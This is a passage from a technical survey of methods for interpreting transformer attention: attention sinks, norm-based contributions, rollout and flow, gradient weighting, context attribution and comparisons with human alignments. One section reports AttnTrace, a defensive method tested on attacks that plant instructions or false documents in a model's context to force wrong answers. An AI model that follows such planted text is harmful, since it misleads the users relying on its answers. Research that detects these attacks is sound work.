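In self-attention, the positions of a text attend to one another. Each position $i$ has a vector $x_i$, from which every head computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value, using three trained matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i \qquad k_i = W_K x_i \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

Position $i$'s query and position $j$'s key determine the attention weight, which then multiplies position $j$'s value:

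$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) \qquad\qquad o_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query, and $W_O$ turns the weighted average back into a full-size vector. In the 2014 translation model, the same hidden state both determined the weight and went into the average. A transformer uses a key for the weight and a value for the average, so a token's key can give it a large weight even when its value adds almost nothing.

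The outputs of all the heads in a layer are added to the vector that was already there. A feed-forward network $F$, which processes each position separately, then adds its own result:

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h o_i^{(h)} \qquad\qquad x_i'' = x_i' + F(x_i')$$

(Most models also rescale the vectors before each step, which these formulas leave out.) The $x_i$ at the start of the first sum is the residual path. It carries each position's vector forward unchanged, and the heads only add to it. Even if every head gives a token's own position zero weight, the token's vector remains in the sum. Every layer has this path, but attention maps don't show it.

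Models that generate text, such as GPT-2 and Llama, also have a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so half of each map is empty.

### Browsing the heads

*Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) presented a tool for viewing a transformer's many attention maps. Its head view covers one or more heads in a layer and draws lines between words, with thicker lines for larger weights. Its model view shows every head in every layer as a thumbnail. Its neuron view shows how the individual numbers in a query and a key combine into a weight.

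In GPT-2, Vig found heads that attend to the previous word and others that link the items of a list or the parts of an acronym. One head seemed to connect pronouns with the people they refer to. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", it linked "She" strongly to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor", and the model's continuations followed the same pattern. Vig suggests that the head may encode gender bias. The continuations already show the bias, and the map adds a possible location for it. Vig chose this head because its pattern resembled pronoun resolution, and he did not test whether changing the head would change the generated text.

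The neuron view can show why a head attends where it does. In one GPT-2 head, attention decreased with distance. The head's query vectors were almost the same for every word except the first, so the words themselves could have little effect on the pattern. A few of the 64 numbers in each vector seemed to account for the decrease. A reader who saw only the attention map for one sentence might have looked for a grammatical explanation.

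The viewer shows how queries and keys produce each attention weight, but not the values that the weights multiply. Vig lists values as a future addition.

### Weight and contribution

Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.7 and another a weight of 0.3. If the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and the second's has length 1, the first adds a vector of length 0.07 to the weighted average and the second adds one of length 0.3. The first token has the darker cell in the attention map but contributes less than a quarter as much as the second.

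Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what each token actually adds. Because the operations are linear, a head's output is a sum with one term for each token, and the length (or norm) of each term is its contribution:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \qquad f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j \qquad \text{contribution of } j = \lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$$

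They applied this norm-based analysis to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. A separator token marks the end of each passage in BERT's input. Earlier researchers had noticed that this token receives remarkably large weights, although changing them made little difference to BERT's predictions. The separator contributed little when measured by norm. Its weight and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vector tended to be short where the weight was large. The correlation was weaker for full stops and commas (−0.25) and close to zero for ordinary words (−0.06).

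BERT also tends to give common words shorter transformed vectors. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its transformed vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. An attention map would therefore not show that BERT discounts words such as "the" in this way.

Kobayashi and colleagues also used weights and norms to pair words in a German–English translation model, then compared the pairs with human alignments. The table gives alignment error rates, for which lower is better:

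| Source word paired with | Layer | Largest weight | Largest norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word the model is about to write | Average of all | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| The word the model is about to write | Best | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The word the model has just written | Average of all | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| The word the model has just written | Best | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Norms did better than weights in every row, and the best result beat fast_align, a standard alignment program, which scored 28.4. But in the best layers, moving the labels by one word helped more than using norms. The early layers attend to the source word that matches the decoder's latest input, which is the previous output word. A map from these layers whose rows are labeled with the next word would look like a poor alignment even if the attention were nearly perfect.

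A norm measures a vector's length but not its direction. If two tokens each add a vector of length 0.5 in opposite directions, the vectors cancel, yet both tokens get the same substantial score. A long vector can also point in a direction that later layers don't use. Ferrando and colleagues' method for translation, described in the section on post-editing, addresses the first problem by comparing each vector with the sum. Neither method can show from one layer alone what reaches the output.

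### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an example of an attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention weight while adding little. In models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token, often a special marker for the start of the text. Vig had already seen many GPT-2 heads put all their weight on the first token and called this null attention.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. The share rises to 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. A map picked at random from the largest model would therefore probably show little besides a bright column for the first token.

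In another model, Gemma 7B, one head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-text marker. In the example, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so attending to the marker roughly turns the head off. For this head, the bright column is better evidence of whether the head is active than of anything about the first token. If an author removes the column and rescales the remaining weights, a weight of 0.05 beside a sink of 0.9 becomes 0.5, which makes an almost inactive head look active.

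One reason sinks form is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to contribute. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that on a task where a model has to respond only at a trigger token, a softmax model with low error must form a sink at all the other positions. In the paper's experiment, a one-layer softmax model put nearly all its weight on the first position whenever there was no trigger. A model whose weights did not have to add up to 1 was about as accurate and put almost no weight there.

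The causal mask helps explain why the first token plays this role. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, every later position can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself, so attention never mixes information from other tokens into its vector.

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks are useful because repeated averaging over many layers would otherwise make the positions' vectors too similar. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma, the change spread more widely through the network without the beginning-of-text marker than with it. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths, and those trained on 128 tokens at a time formed almost no sinks. The Gemma result is the weaker evidence, because removing a marker that was always present in training can do other damage. In two of their small models,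 trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss from about 2.7 to more than 7.5.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how sinks form in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add enormous values to a few dimensions of the sink token's vector. The rescaling step before each later block then makes this vector nearly the same for any text, so heads can use it as a fixed target. When Sun and colleagues changed how the model rescales its vectors, the enormous values disappeared but the sinks remained. They could also suppress either the enormous values or the sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. This counts against Barbero and colleagues' stronger claim that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts, although ordinary text prediction may not be a demanding test of long contexts.

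GPT-2's attention sink forms in another way. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces it to the first layer's feed-forward network, the matrix that produces the keys and a constant term in the queries, and finds that different architectures form sinks through different circuits. Such work explains why a head attends where it does, which an attention map can't show, but so far it mostly covers this one simple pattern.

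*BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that sinks carry global information that affects the output.

### Architectures with weaker sinks

Newer models can give a head another way to add nothing. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, and MiMo-V2-Flash add a trained number $b$ for each head to the denominator of the softmax, as the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

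*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this equals the ordinary softmax weight multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1, which is the same for every token:

$$g = \frac{\sum_k e^{s_k}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

With the scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the first section and $b = 3$, the gate is about 0.36, and the weights fall from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would leave the gate almost fully open and the weights almost unchanged, whereas an ordinary softmax gives the same weights in both cases. The row's total now reflects how large the scores are, and a map that rescales every row to sum to 1 would lose that information.

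The extra term doesn't always replace the old sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the term absorbed most of the sink-like weight in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The paper's final model leaves the term out. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found first-token sinks in GPT-OSS. It suggests that the model continues to use the first token to add a constant to its calculations because the extra term has no value vector of its own. The survey's evidence fits this explanation, since training with an extra key and value for each head eliminated the sinks.

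*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a gate after the attention step. The gate scales the head's output by a trained function of the current position's vector, so the model can turn a head down without shifting its attention weight to another token. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate also lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76.

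These maps look cleaner, but they have a new limitation because they don't show the gate's value. When the gate is nearly closed, the whole row has little effect, however sensible its pattern. Readers therefore need that value alongside the map, just as they need $p_{\text{gen}}$ to interpret copying weights in See and colleagues' summarizer.

### Attention rollout

By the upper layers, each position's vector mixes information from many tokens, so a weight on a position is not a weight on the word below it. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed tracing the weights back to the input. Their simpler method, attention rollout, has three steps:

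1. Average the attention maps of all the heads in each layer to get one matrix $W_l$.
2. Allow for the residual path by mixing this matrix equally with the identity matrix, in which every position attends only to itself: $A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$.
3. Multiply the matrices from the top layer down to the first: $R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$.

Consider a text of two tokens and a network of two layers. The rows are the positions that attend, and the columns are the positions they attend to:

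$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Mixing in the residual path gives

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second token can reach the first position at the top by two routes. It can pass through the first position in the middle, with a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, or through the second, with a weight of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Together these make 0.43. Calculating the other entries in the same way gives

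$$R = A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.57 & 0.43 \\ 0.36 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the top layer's map, the first position places 0.2 of its attention on the second token. The rollout weight is 0.43 because the previous layer had already mixed much of the second token into the first position.

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the same connections as pipes and the weights in $A_1$ and $A_2$ as their capacities. It calculates the most that could flow between a position at the top and one input token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The two routes from the first position to the second token carry 0.4 and 0.1, for a total of 0.5. The routes from the same position to the first token carry 0.6 and 0.1, for a total of 0.7. These totals need not add up to 1.

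To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. They then replaced one word at a time with an unknown token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, they calculated the average rank correlation between these changes and each kind of attention:

| | First layer | Third layer | Top layer |
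|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the top layer, rollout and flow tracked importance much better than raw attention weights did. But raw attention in the first layer, where each vector still mostly represents its own word, did almost as well. On a larger pretrained model that classified film reviews by sentiment, all three methods barely tracked importance. Across 100 examples, their top-layer correlations with gradients, another measure of importance, were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

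Both methods use only the attention weights, so they leave out the lengths of the value vectors and the effects of the feed-forward networks. The equal split between attention and the residual path is an assumption, applied to every token and layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for what rollout calculates, not for the exact course of the hidden states. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout also gives the same result whichever answer is being explained. It therefore doesn't show which words favoured one label over another, a weakness it shares with ESIM's maps for textual entailment.

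Causal masks make rollout harder to use on language models. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods will favour early tokens there, and sinks make this much worse. Suppose every position gives 80% of its attention to the first token in every layer. Rollout's equal split halves this, so at each layer 40% of the weight still on other tokens moves to the first token. It never leaves, since that token attends only to itself. After ten layers, less than 1% of the total is left for the rest of the text. *AtMan* (2023) reports that an adapted version of rollout did poorly on a generative model, with a mean average precision of 23.1 in finding the relevant words in question-answering passages. AtMan's own method, which changes the attention to each token and measures the effect, scored 73.7.

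The computation needed for flow also grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the text multiplies the work by 16, compared with 4 for rollout, by Abnar and Zuidema's calculation. Flow's mathematical appeal is that its values are Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a payoff fairly among players. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) recount this result in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, and add that raw attention weights provably can't be Shapley values. But the payoff being divided is the flow through the attention graph, and dividing that fairly need not divide the model's answer fairly.

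### Gradient-weighted attention

Multiplying each weight by a gradient, the sensitivity of an answer's score to that weight, ties the map to a particular answer. Eggen and colleagues describe a version called Grad-SAM, which sets negative gradients to zero and averages over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l,h} \alpha_{ij}^{(l,h)} \, \max\left(0, \frac{\partial\, \text{score}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}^{(l,h)}}\right)$$

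When each attention weight is multiplied by its gradient, a weight of 0.7 with a gradient of 0.1 contributes 0.07, while a weight of 0.3 with a gradient of 2 contributes 0.6. Large weights on sinks contribute little when changing them would hardly affect the score. The map can also differ between labels, as Ghaeini and colleagues' saliency maps did.

In Pandey and colleagues' tests on recommenders, gradient-weighted attention picked out important items more reliably than raw attention, though not in every model.

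When gradient-weighted attention sets negative gradients to zero, it removes every token that counted against the answer from the map. The word "not" could therefore be missing from a map for the label "entailment" even if it nearly changed the result. The calculation also treats each attention weight as if it could change alone, although the softmax forces the others to change with it.

### Tracing an answer to its context

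Language models now often answer questions from long documents, and attention offers a cheap way to ask which passage an answer came from. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, describe the obvious baseline. For a passage $C$ and an answer $Y$, it averages the attention from every answer token to every passage token over all layers and heads:

$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|\,|Y|\,L\,H} \sum_{i \in C} \sum_{j \in Y} \sum_{l,h} \alpha_{ji}^{(l,h)}$$

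Averaging attention across heads gives a single number for each passage, so there is no need to choose a head. But the average weights an inactive head the same as one that locates the answer. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), the model Phi-3.5-mini uses a report to answer a question about a football player's shortest field goal. One head attends to the three distances the answer mentions, while others attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. The plain average is highest for an apparently arbitrary token.

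Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore learn how much to trust each head. Their method, AT2, gives every head a coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ and scores a passage by the weighted sum of the attention it receives. To set the coefficients, they hide random parts of each of 2,000 training examples 32 times and record how the probability of the model's answer changes. They then choose the coefficients that best predict these changes. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of running the model once.

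AT2 predicted the effects of removing text about as well as methods that run many removals for each new answer, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did poorly. This is strong evidence that attention weights contain information about what a model depends on. However, that information became reliable only after the researchers had measured dependence directly. A head's coefficient also shows only that its attention predicts the effect of a removal, not that the head causes the effect.

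Wang and colleagues trace the baseline's failures to two other problems. First, most of the attention within a passage falls on a few tokens, often full stops, and the rest is noise that dilutes the average. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect information about the sentence, much as Mohankumar and colleagues suggested for punctuation in recurrent networks. Second, attention spreads out when several passages support the same answer. If one passage would receive 0.6 of the attention, five equivalent ones might receive 0.12 each, even though any one of them would be enough.

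AttnTrace averages only the five tokens with the most attention in each passage. It also repeats the calculation 30 times with a random 40% of the passages, so that equivalent passages compete less often. Wang and colleagues tested it on attacks in which someone plants text in the context to make a model give a false answer. Each method named five passages, and the table gives the share of these that the attacker had planted:

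| Method | Planted instructions (MuSiQue) | Planted false documents (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Plain average of attention | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| TracLLM, which tests many combinations of passages | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Removing one passage at a time fails here because the remaining copies keep the answer the same. Attention has an advantage in such cases. AT2 did worse than the plain average on the false documents, which suggests that its coefficients don't always carry over to a new task.

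Planted text is easier to identify than ordinary evidence, since an attacker writes it to produce one particular answer and often includes that answer word for word. Wang and colleagues could not read GPT-5's attention weights, so they gave its answers to a small Llama model and used Llama's attention to identify the passages. Llama's attention can't record what happened inside GPT-5, so it must have picked out the passages because they matched the answer. Removing them cut the attack's success rate from 60% to 0%, which showed that GPT-5 depended on them.

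### Attention to false claims

Researchers also compare attention between right and wrong answers. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but models often answered no when X was false. For the false claims, Nguyen and Salim measured how much attention the prompt's last token gave to the claim, averaged over all heads and layers.

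The share was higher for wrong answers than for right ones in all ten models, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. In one Qwen model, it was 3.8% for right answers and 7.1% for wrong ones. In the largest Llama model, which made only 23 mistakes, it was 1.1% and 1.6%. Longer claims could receive more attention because they have more tokens, but the same nine differences remained significant after adjusting for length.

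Answers thus tended to be worse when the model attended more to the relevant words. A bright patch over the claim in an attention map would be weak evidence of an error, even though it could look as if the model had read the question carefully.

The correlation doesn't show that the attention caused the errors. Nguyen and Salim found that many models were checking whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it, which could produce both the extra attention and the wrong answer. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four ways of stating a belief. Weakening the attention to the claim clearly helped only one of the ten models.

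The average also doesn't show where the difference comes from. The share could rise because a few heads concentrate on the claim, or because many heads move a little weight away from the first token. Reporting the difference for each head, along with the lengths of the value vectors, would distinguish between these explanations.

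## Comparison with human alignments and readers' judgements

Most of the researchers described so far judged their maps by eye. For translation, one can instead score a map by counting how often the largest weight falls on the source word that a bilingual person would match to the translated word. For tasks without such word pairs, some researchers have shown maps to readers and collected ratings.

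### Alignment error rate

When people align a sentence with its translation by hand, they mark some links between words as sure and others as merely possible. Alignment error rate (AER) compares these links with the ones a program proposes. With $A$ for the proposed links, $S$ for the sure ones, and $P$ for the sure and possible ones together, it is

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

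Suppose annotators marked four sure links and one possible link, and a model proposes three of the sure links, the possible one and a wrong one. Three of its five links are in $S$ and four are in $P$, so AER is 1 − (3 + 4)/(5 + 4), or about 0.22. Papers often multiply this by 100, which gives 22. Without the wrong link, the score would have been 12.5. *A Supervised Word Alignment Method based on Cross-Language Span Prediction* (2020) advises using AER sparingly, citing an earlier criticism that it "favors precision", meaning that it is lenient towards programs that propose few but safe links.

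To score attention this way, researchers usually link each output word to the source word with the largest weight and ignore the other weights. Li points out that annotators couldn't provide a reference for the full set of weights, because nobody can say whether a word deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.4. Researchers also feed the model the human translation word by word, since its own translation would probably differ from the one the annotators aligned. AER therefore describes attention for a human translation, whereas most published maps show attention for the model's own output.

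### Nouns and verbs

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, compared attention with 10,534 hand-made links in 508 German–English sentence pairs. They trained two recurrent translation models, one of which also fed the result of each attention step into the next. This model had an alignment error rate (AER, where lower is better) of 37, against 60 for the simpler one. GIZA++, a long-established statistical alignment program, scored 31, though it had the advantage of combining alignments from both translation directions. The model with the better alignments also translated better, with a BLEU score of 27.18 against 23.85.

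This might suggest that attention should follow human alignments as closely as possible, but the results for different types of word complicate the picture. To use all the weights, Ghader and Monz calculated a loss for each output word. If annotators linked the word to $n$ source words, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{linked}} \log \alpha_i$$

A word with one counterpart has a loss of 0.11 if the counterpart's attention weight is 0.9, and 1.61 if it is 0.2. In the better model, the average loss was almost twice as high for verbs as for nouns, although annotators linked both to about one source word on average. Yet the model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns, and for verbs, poor agreement between attention and the annotators' links was less closely related to poor predictions than it was for nouns.

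Ghader and Monz conclude that a model needs to attend to other parts of the sentence to translate a verb. This is plausible because a verb's subject and object can help determine its translation, but a weak correlation doesn't establish it. The decoder might predict many verbs largely from the words it has already generated, in which case the attention weights would matter little.

The difference between nouns and verbs may help explain why training attention to follow alignments produced mixed results. According to Ghader and Monz, one attempt brought large improvements on online shopping texts, which contain many product names, but little or no improvement on more common kinds of text.

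### One word off

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with alignments from fast_align, a statistical program, rather than with human alignments. They checked how often the source word chosen by fast_align also had the largest attention weight. The two matched for 72.5% to 78.0% of words in five translation directions, but for only 14.9% from German to English. In their German–English map, every link seemed to be one position off, even though the system translated well.

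Koehn and Knowles had seen the same mismatch with other training data and know of no intuitive explanation for it. The hidden state next to the expected word may have supplied the information the decoder needed, since each hidden state also carries information about neighbouring words.

In transformers, a map can also be one step off because of its labels, as Kobayashi and colleagues found. *Accurate Online Posterior Alignments for Principled Lexically-Constrained Decoding* (2022) reports error rates for plain attention and for a shifted version, which reads the weights for a word one step later, when that word is the decoder's input:

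| Method | German–English | English–French | Romanian–English | English–Hindi | Japanese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | 29.2 | 16.9 | 31.4 | 43.8 | 57.1 |
| Shifted attention | 16.9 | 7.8 | 24.3 | 30.9 | 46.2 |
| GIZA++ | 18.6 | 5.5 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 39.7 |

Shifted attention did better than GIZA++ on three of the five language pairs, while plain attention did worse on all of them.

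Comparing error rates is safest within a single study. On nearly the same German–English sentences, GIZA++ has an error rate of 31 in Ghader and Monz's paper and 18.7 in Li's tutorial.

### Alignment from current models

The best current aligners no longer rely on the attention weights of a translation model. *OmniAlign* (2026) lists error rates between 1.9 and 14.3 on five language pairs for BinaryAlign, which learns from hand-aligned sentences, but finds that it generalizes poorly to data unlike its training data. Other aligners need no hand-aligned sentences because they match words whose vectors are similar in a multilingual model. With one such model, *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) reports an error rate of 4.0 for English–French but 43.1 for English–Japanese. Statistical aligners remain useful for less common languages. In *Crowdsourcing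 Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026), a statistical aligner did better than vector matching on Piedmontese, a regional language of Italy.

Some attention heads in large language models still track word alignment. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes heads that attend to source words from heads that attend to neighbouring words or to prompt cues such as a language name. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking, uses eight heads of a Gemma model for each language pair. To find them, its developers had GPT-5-mini align the words of sample translations, then checked how often each head's largest weight fell on the aligned word.

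In a check on 78 texts, an average of 17% of the attention went to the source text and 81% went to other parts of the prompt. An attention map cropped to the source words would look like an alignment but leave out most of the attention.

### Alignment and dependence

A low error rate shows that attention links words that translate one another, but a translation can also depend on words that no annotator would link. For example, the choice between "has" and "have" in English may depend on the German verb's subject, but an annotator would link the English verb only to the German verb. An attention map that accurately showed this dependence would have a higher error rate as a result.

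One comparison in Li's tutorial is consistent with this. A method that removes source words one at a time, and links each output word to the one whose removal affects it most, has an error rate of 42.8 on the German–English sentences, compared with 32.6 for averaged attention in a transformer. The removal method agrees less with human alignments even though it measures dependence more directly. However, the two results come from different studies, and removing a word can have side effects because it can leave the sentence ungrammatical.

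### Crowd workers and sentiment

Outside translation, *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* has the clearest comparison of attention maps by readers. The task was to decide whether one person or group in a news sentence feels positive, negative or neutral about something else in it. Crowd workers compared maps from two versions of an LSTM network, one trained normally and one whose attention was also trained on words that people had marked. Both versions had answered all 200 examples correctly with a confidence above 0.5. Workers said whether each map was a sensible explanation and, if both were, which they preferred.

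In about 700 judgements, workers called the ordinary attention maps sensible 87.9% of the time and the maps trained on human-marked words sensible 93.3% of the time. They judged the trained map better in 34.7% of cases and the ordinary one better in 18.0%, with the rest tied. Training made the maps somewhat more plausible, although most of the ordinary maps already seemed reasonable.

The researchers also tested whether the trained attention was faithful. They replaced each word with an unknown token to find the word whose replacement reduced the network's confidence most. They then went through the words from the largest attention weight down until they reached that word. On the news data, this took an average of 16.98 words, more than in a random order, so the maps that readers preferred were a poor guide to the word that mattered most to the network.

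On a smaller dataset about whether one thing helps or harms another, the same training did make attention more faithful. For correct predictions, the average number of words needed fell from 8.46 to 2.02. The researchers suspect the difference comes from the human markings, which were longer in the news data and included words the network didn't need. Readers preferred the trained maps even where attention was unfaithful, so their preference can't show whether the training made attention more faithful.

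### Conversations and medical codes

The two human evaluations of attention mentioned in Belinkov and Glass's survey are small. In *Paying Attention to Attention*, Freeman, Merriman and colleagues (2018) studied a network that decides when an airline's chatbot should transfer a customer to a human agent. The attention weights on the customer's messages were meant to show the agent what had gone wrong, but in some conversations the weights were almost equal. For these conversations, Freeman and colleagues shaded each message by how the weights had changed during the conversation.

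Three reviewers who had never used the chatbot looked at 85 such conversations. They rated how well the shading marked the messages that had led to the handover, from 0 for complete disagreement to 10 for perfect agreement, and the average was 6. This is modest support for the new shading but little evidence about ordinary attention maps, which the reviewers didn't rate. The reviewers couldn't see which messages had affected the network, so they could only judge which ones seemed like good reasons for a handover.

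Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, included a more informative comparison. Their convolutional network reads a hospital discharge summary and assigns codes for diagnoses and procedures, with a separate set of attention weights for each code. For 100 predicted codes, a physician saw a short passage chosen by each of four methods, without knowing which method had chosen it. He selected every passage that adequately explained the code and could mark some as highly informative:

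| How the passage was chosen | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Largest attention weight | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Word weights in a logistic regression model | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The differences between the top two rows are too small to mean much with one physician and 100 codes. The method in the second row doesn't use the trained network. It searches the summary for words that resemble the code's description, so its passages can't show how the network chose the code, yet the physician found them about as informative as those in the first row. Mullenbach and colleagues note that this method had an unfair advantage because they left out cases where it found no matching words, about 12% of the test data.

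Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, found this evaluation difficult to replicate and used a classifier's ratings instead of a physician's. They trained simple linear models to imitate the outputs of a version of Mullenbach and colleagues' network. The classifier rated 65 of 99 passages from the linear models as informative, compared with 48 from the network's own attention. The linear models therefore gave more plausible explanations by this measure than the network they imitated, but it is uncertain how well the classifier's ratings reflect a physician's judgement.

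### When a good map should look wrong

As with the clues in SNLI, a faithful map should look odd to people when the model relies on a bad clue. Freeman and colleagues describe a possible case. A customer asked an airline's chatbot about transporting a pet, and the new shading gave a fairly high weight to the message "live animal embargos". They attribute the weight to the word "live", which customers often use when asking for a live representative. If they are right, the shading exposed a flaw in the network, and a reviewer who gave it a low score for marking an irrelevant message would have penalized it for being accurate. But this explanation is uncertain because a message containing only "petsafe" had the same shade.

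Asking people to predict what a model will do avoids some of this problem. Someone who learns from an odd-looking map that a chatbot reacts to "live" could still predict that it will mishandle questions about live animals. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran such a test with 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool and a network that identifies birds in photos. They divided the participants into nine groups. One group saw only the network's predictions, and each of the others also saw one type of explanation. Participants then predicted which images the network would classify correctly.

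The researchers measured trust by how often these judgements were right, separately for the network's successes and failures, and combined the two into a measure of reliance. Five groups saw heat maps that highlighted parts of the image, and neither their trust nor their reliance differed significantly from that of the group without explanations. Two other types of explanation did significantly better. One showed how much the network relied on concepts such as stripes, and the other showed what change to the image would have led to a different answer. Participants rated the heat maps' usefulness at 1.5 to 2.1 out of 9, compared with more than 7 for these two.

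Despite the paper's title, this is only indirect evidence about attention maps for text. Akula and Zhu use "attention" for heat maps in general, and none of the five methods they tested, which include LIME and gradient-based methods, plots a language model's attention weights. They chose images because they considered heat maps more faithful there, so their result suggests that even a faithful heat map may not help people predict a model's mistakes. Success in such a test also wouldn't prove that a map is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever its answer is wrong, would help people predict its errors very well.

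## Tests that change attention and watch the output

Only an experiment can show whether a model's output depends on the words an attention map highlights, because a reader can only judge whether the map looks sensible. In 2019, several research groups ran such experiments, mostly on small text classifiers. They agreed on many of the measurements but disagreed about what to conclude from them.

### Correlation, shuffling and search

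The dispute began with *Attention is not Explanation*, in which Jain and Wallace tested bidirectional LSTMs with one layer of attention. The last layer of these networks receives only the attention-weighted average of the hidden states, whereas Rocktäschel and colleagues' inference models also have a path that bypasses attention. For SNLI, the attention weights cover the premise and depend on the final hidden state of the hypothesis.

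Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. To test agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by the gradient (calculated with the attention weights held fixed), and by leave-one-out importance (the change in the output when a word is deleted).

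They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. At τ = 0.4, the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs. The table shows the average correlation with attention, with a range where the labels or tasks differed:

| Data | Gradient | Leave-one-out | Gradient, no recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
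| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Tweets about drug side effects | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Hospital summaries, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
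| Hospital summaries, type of anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
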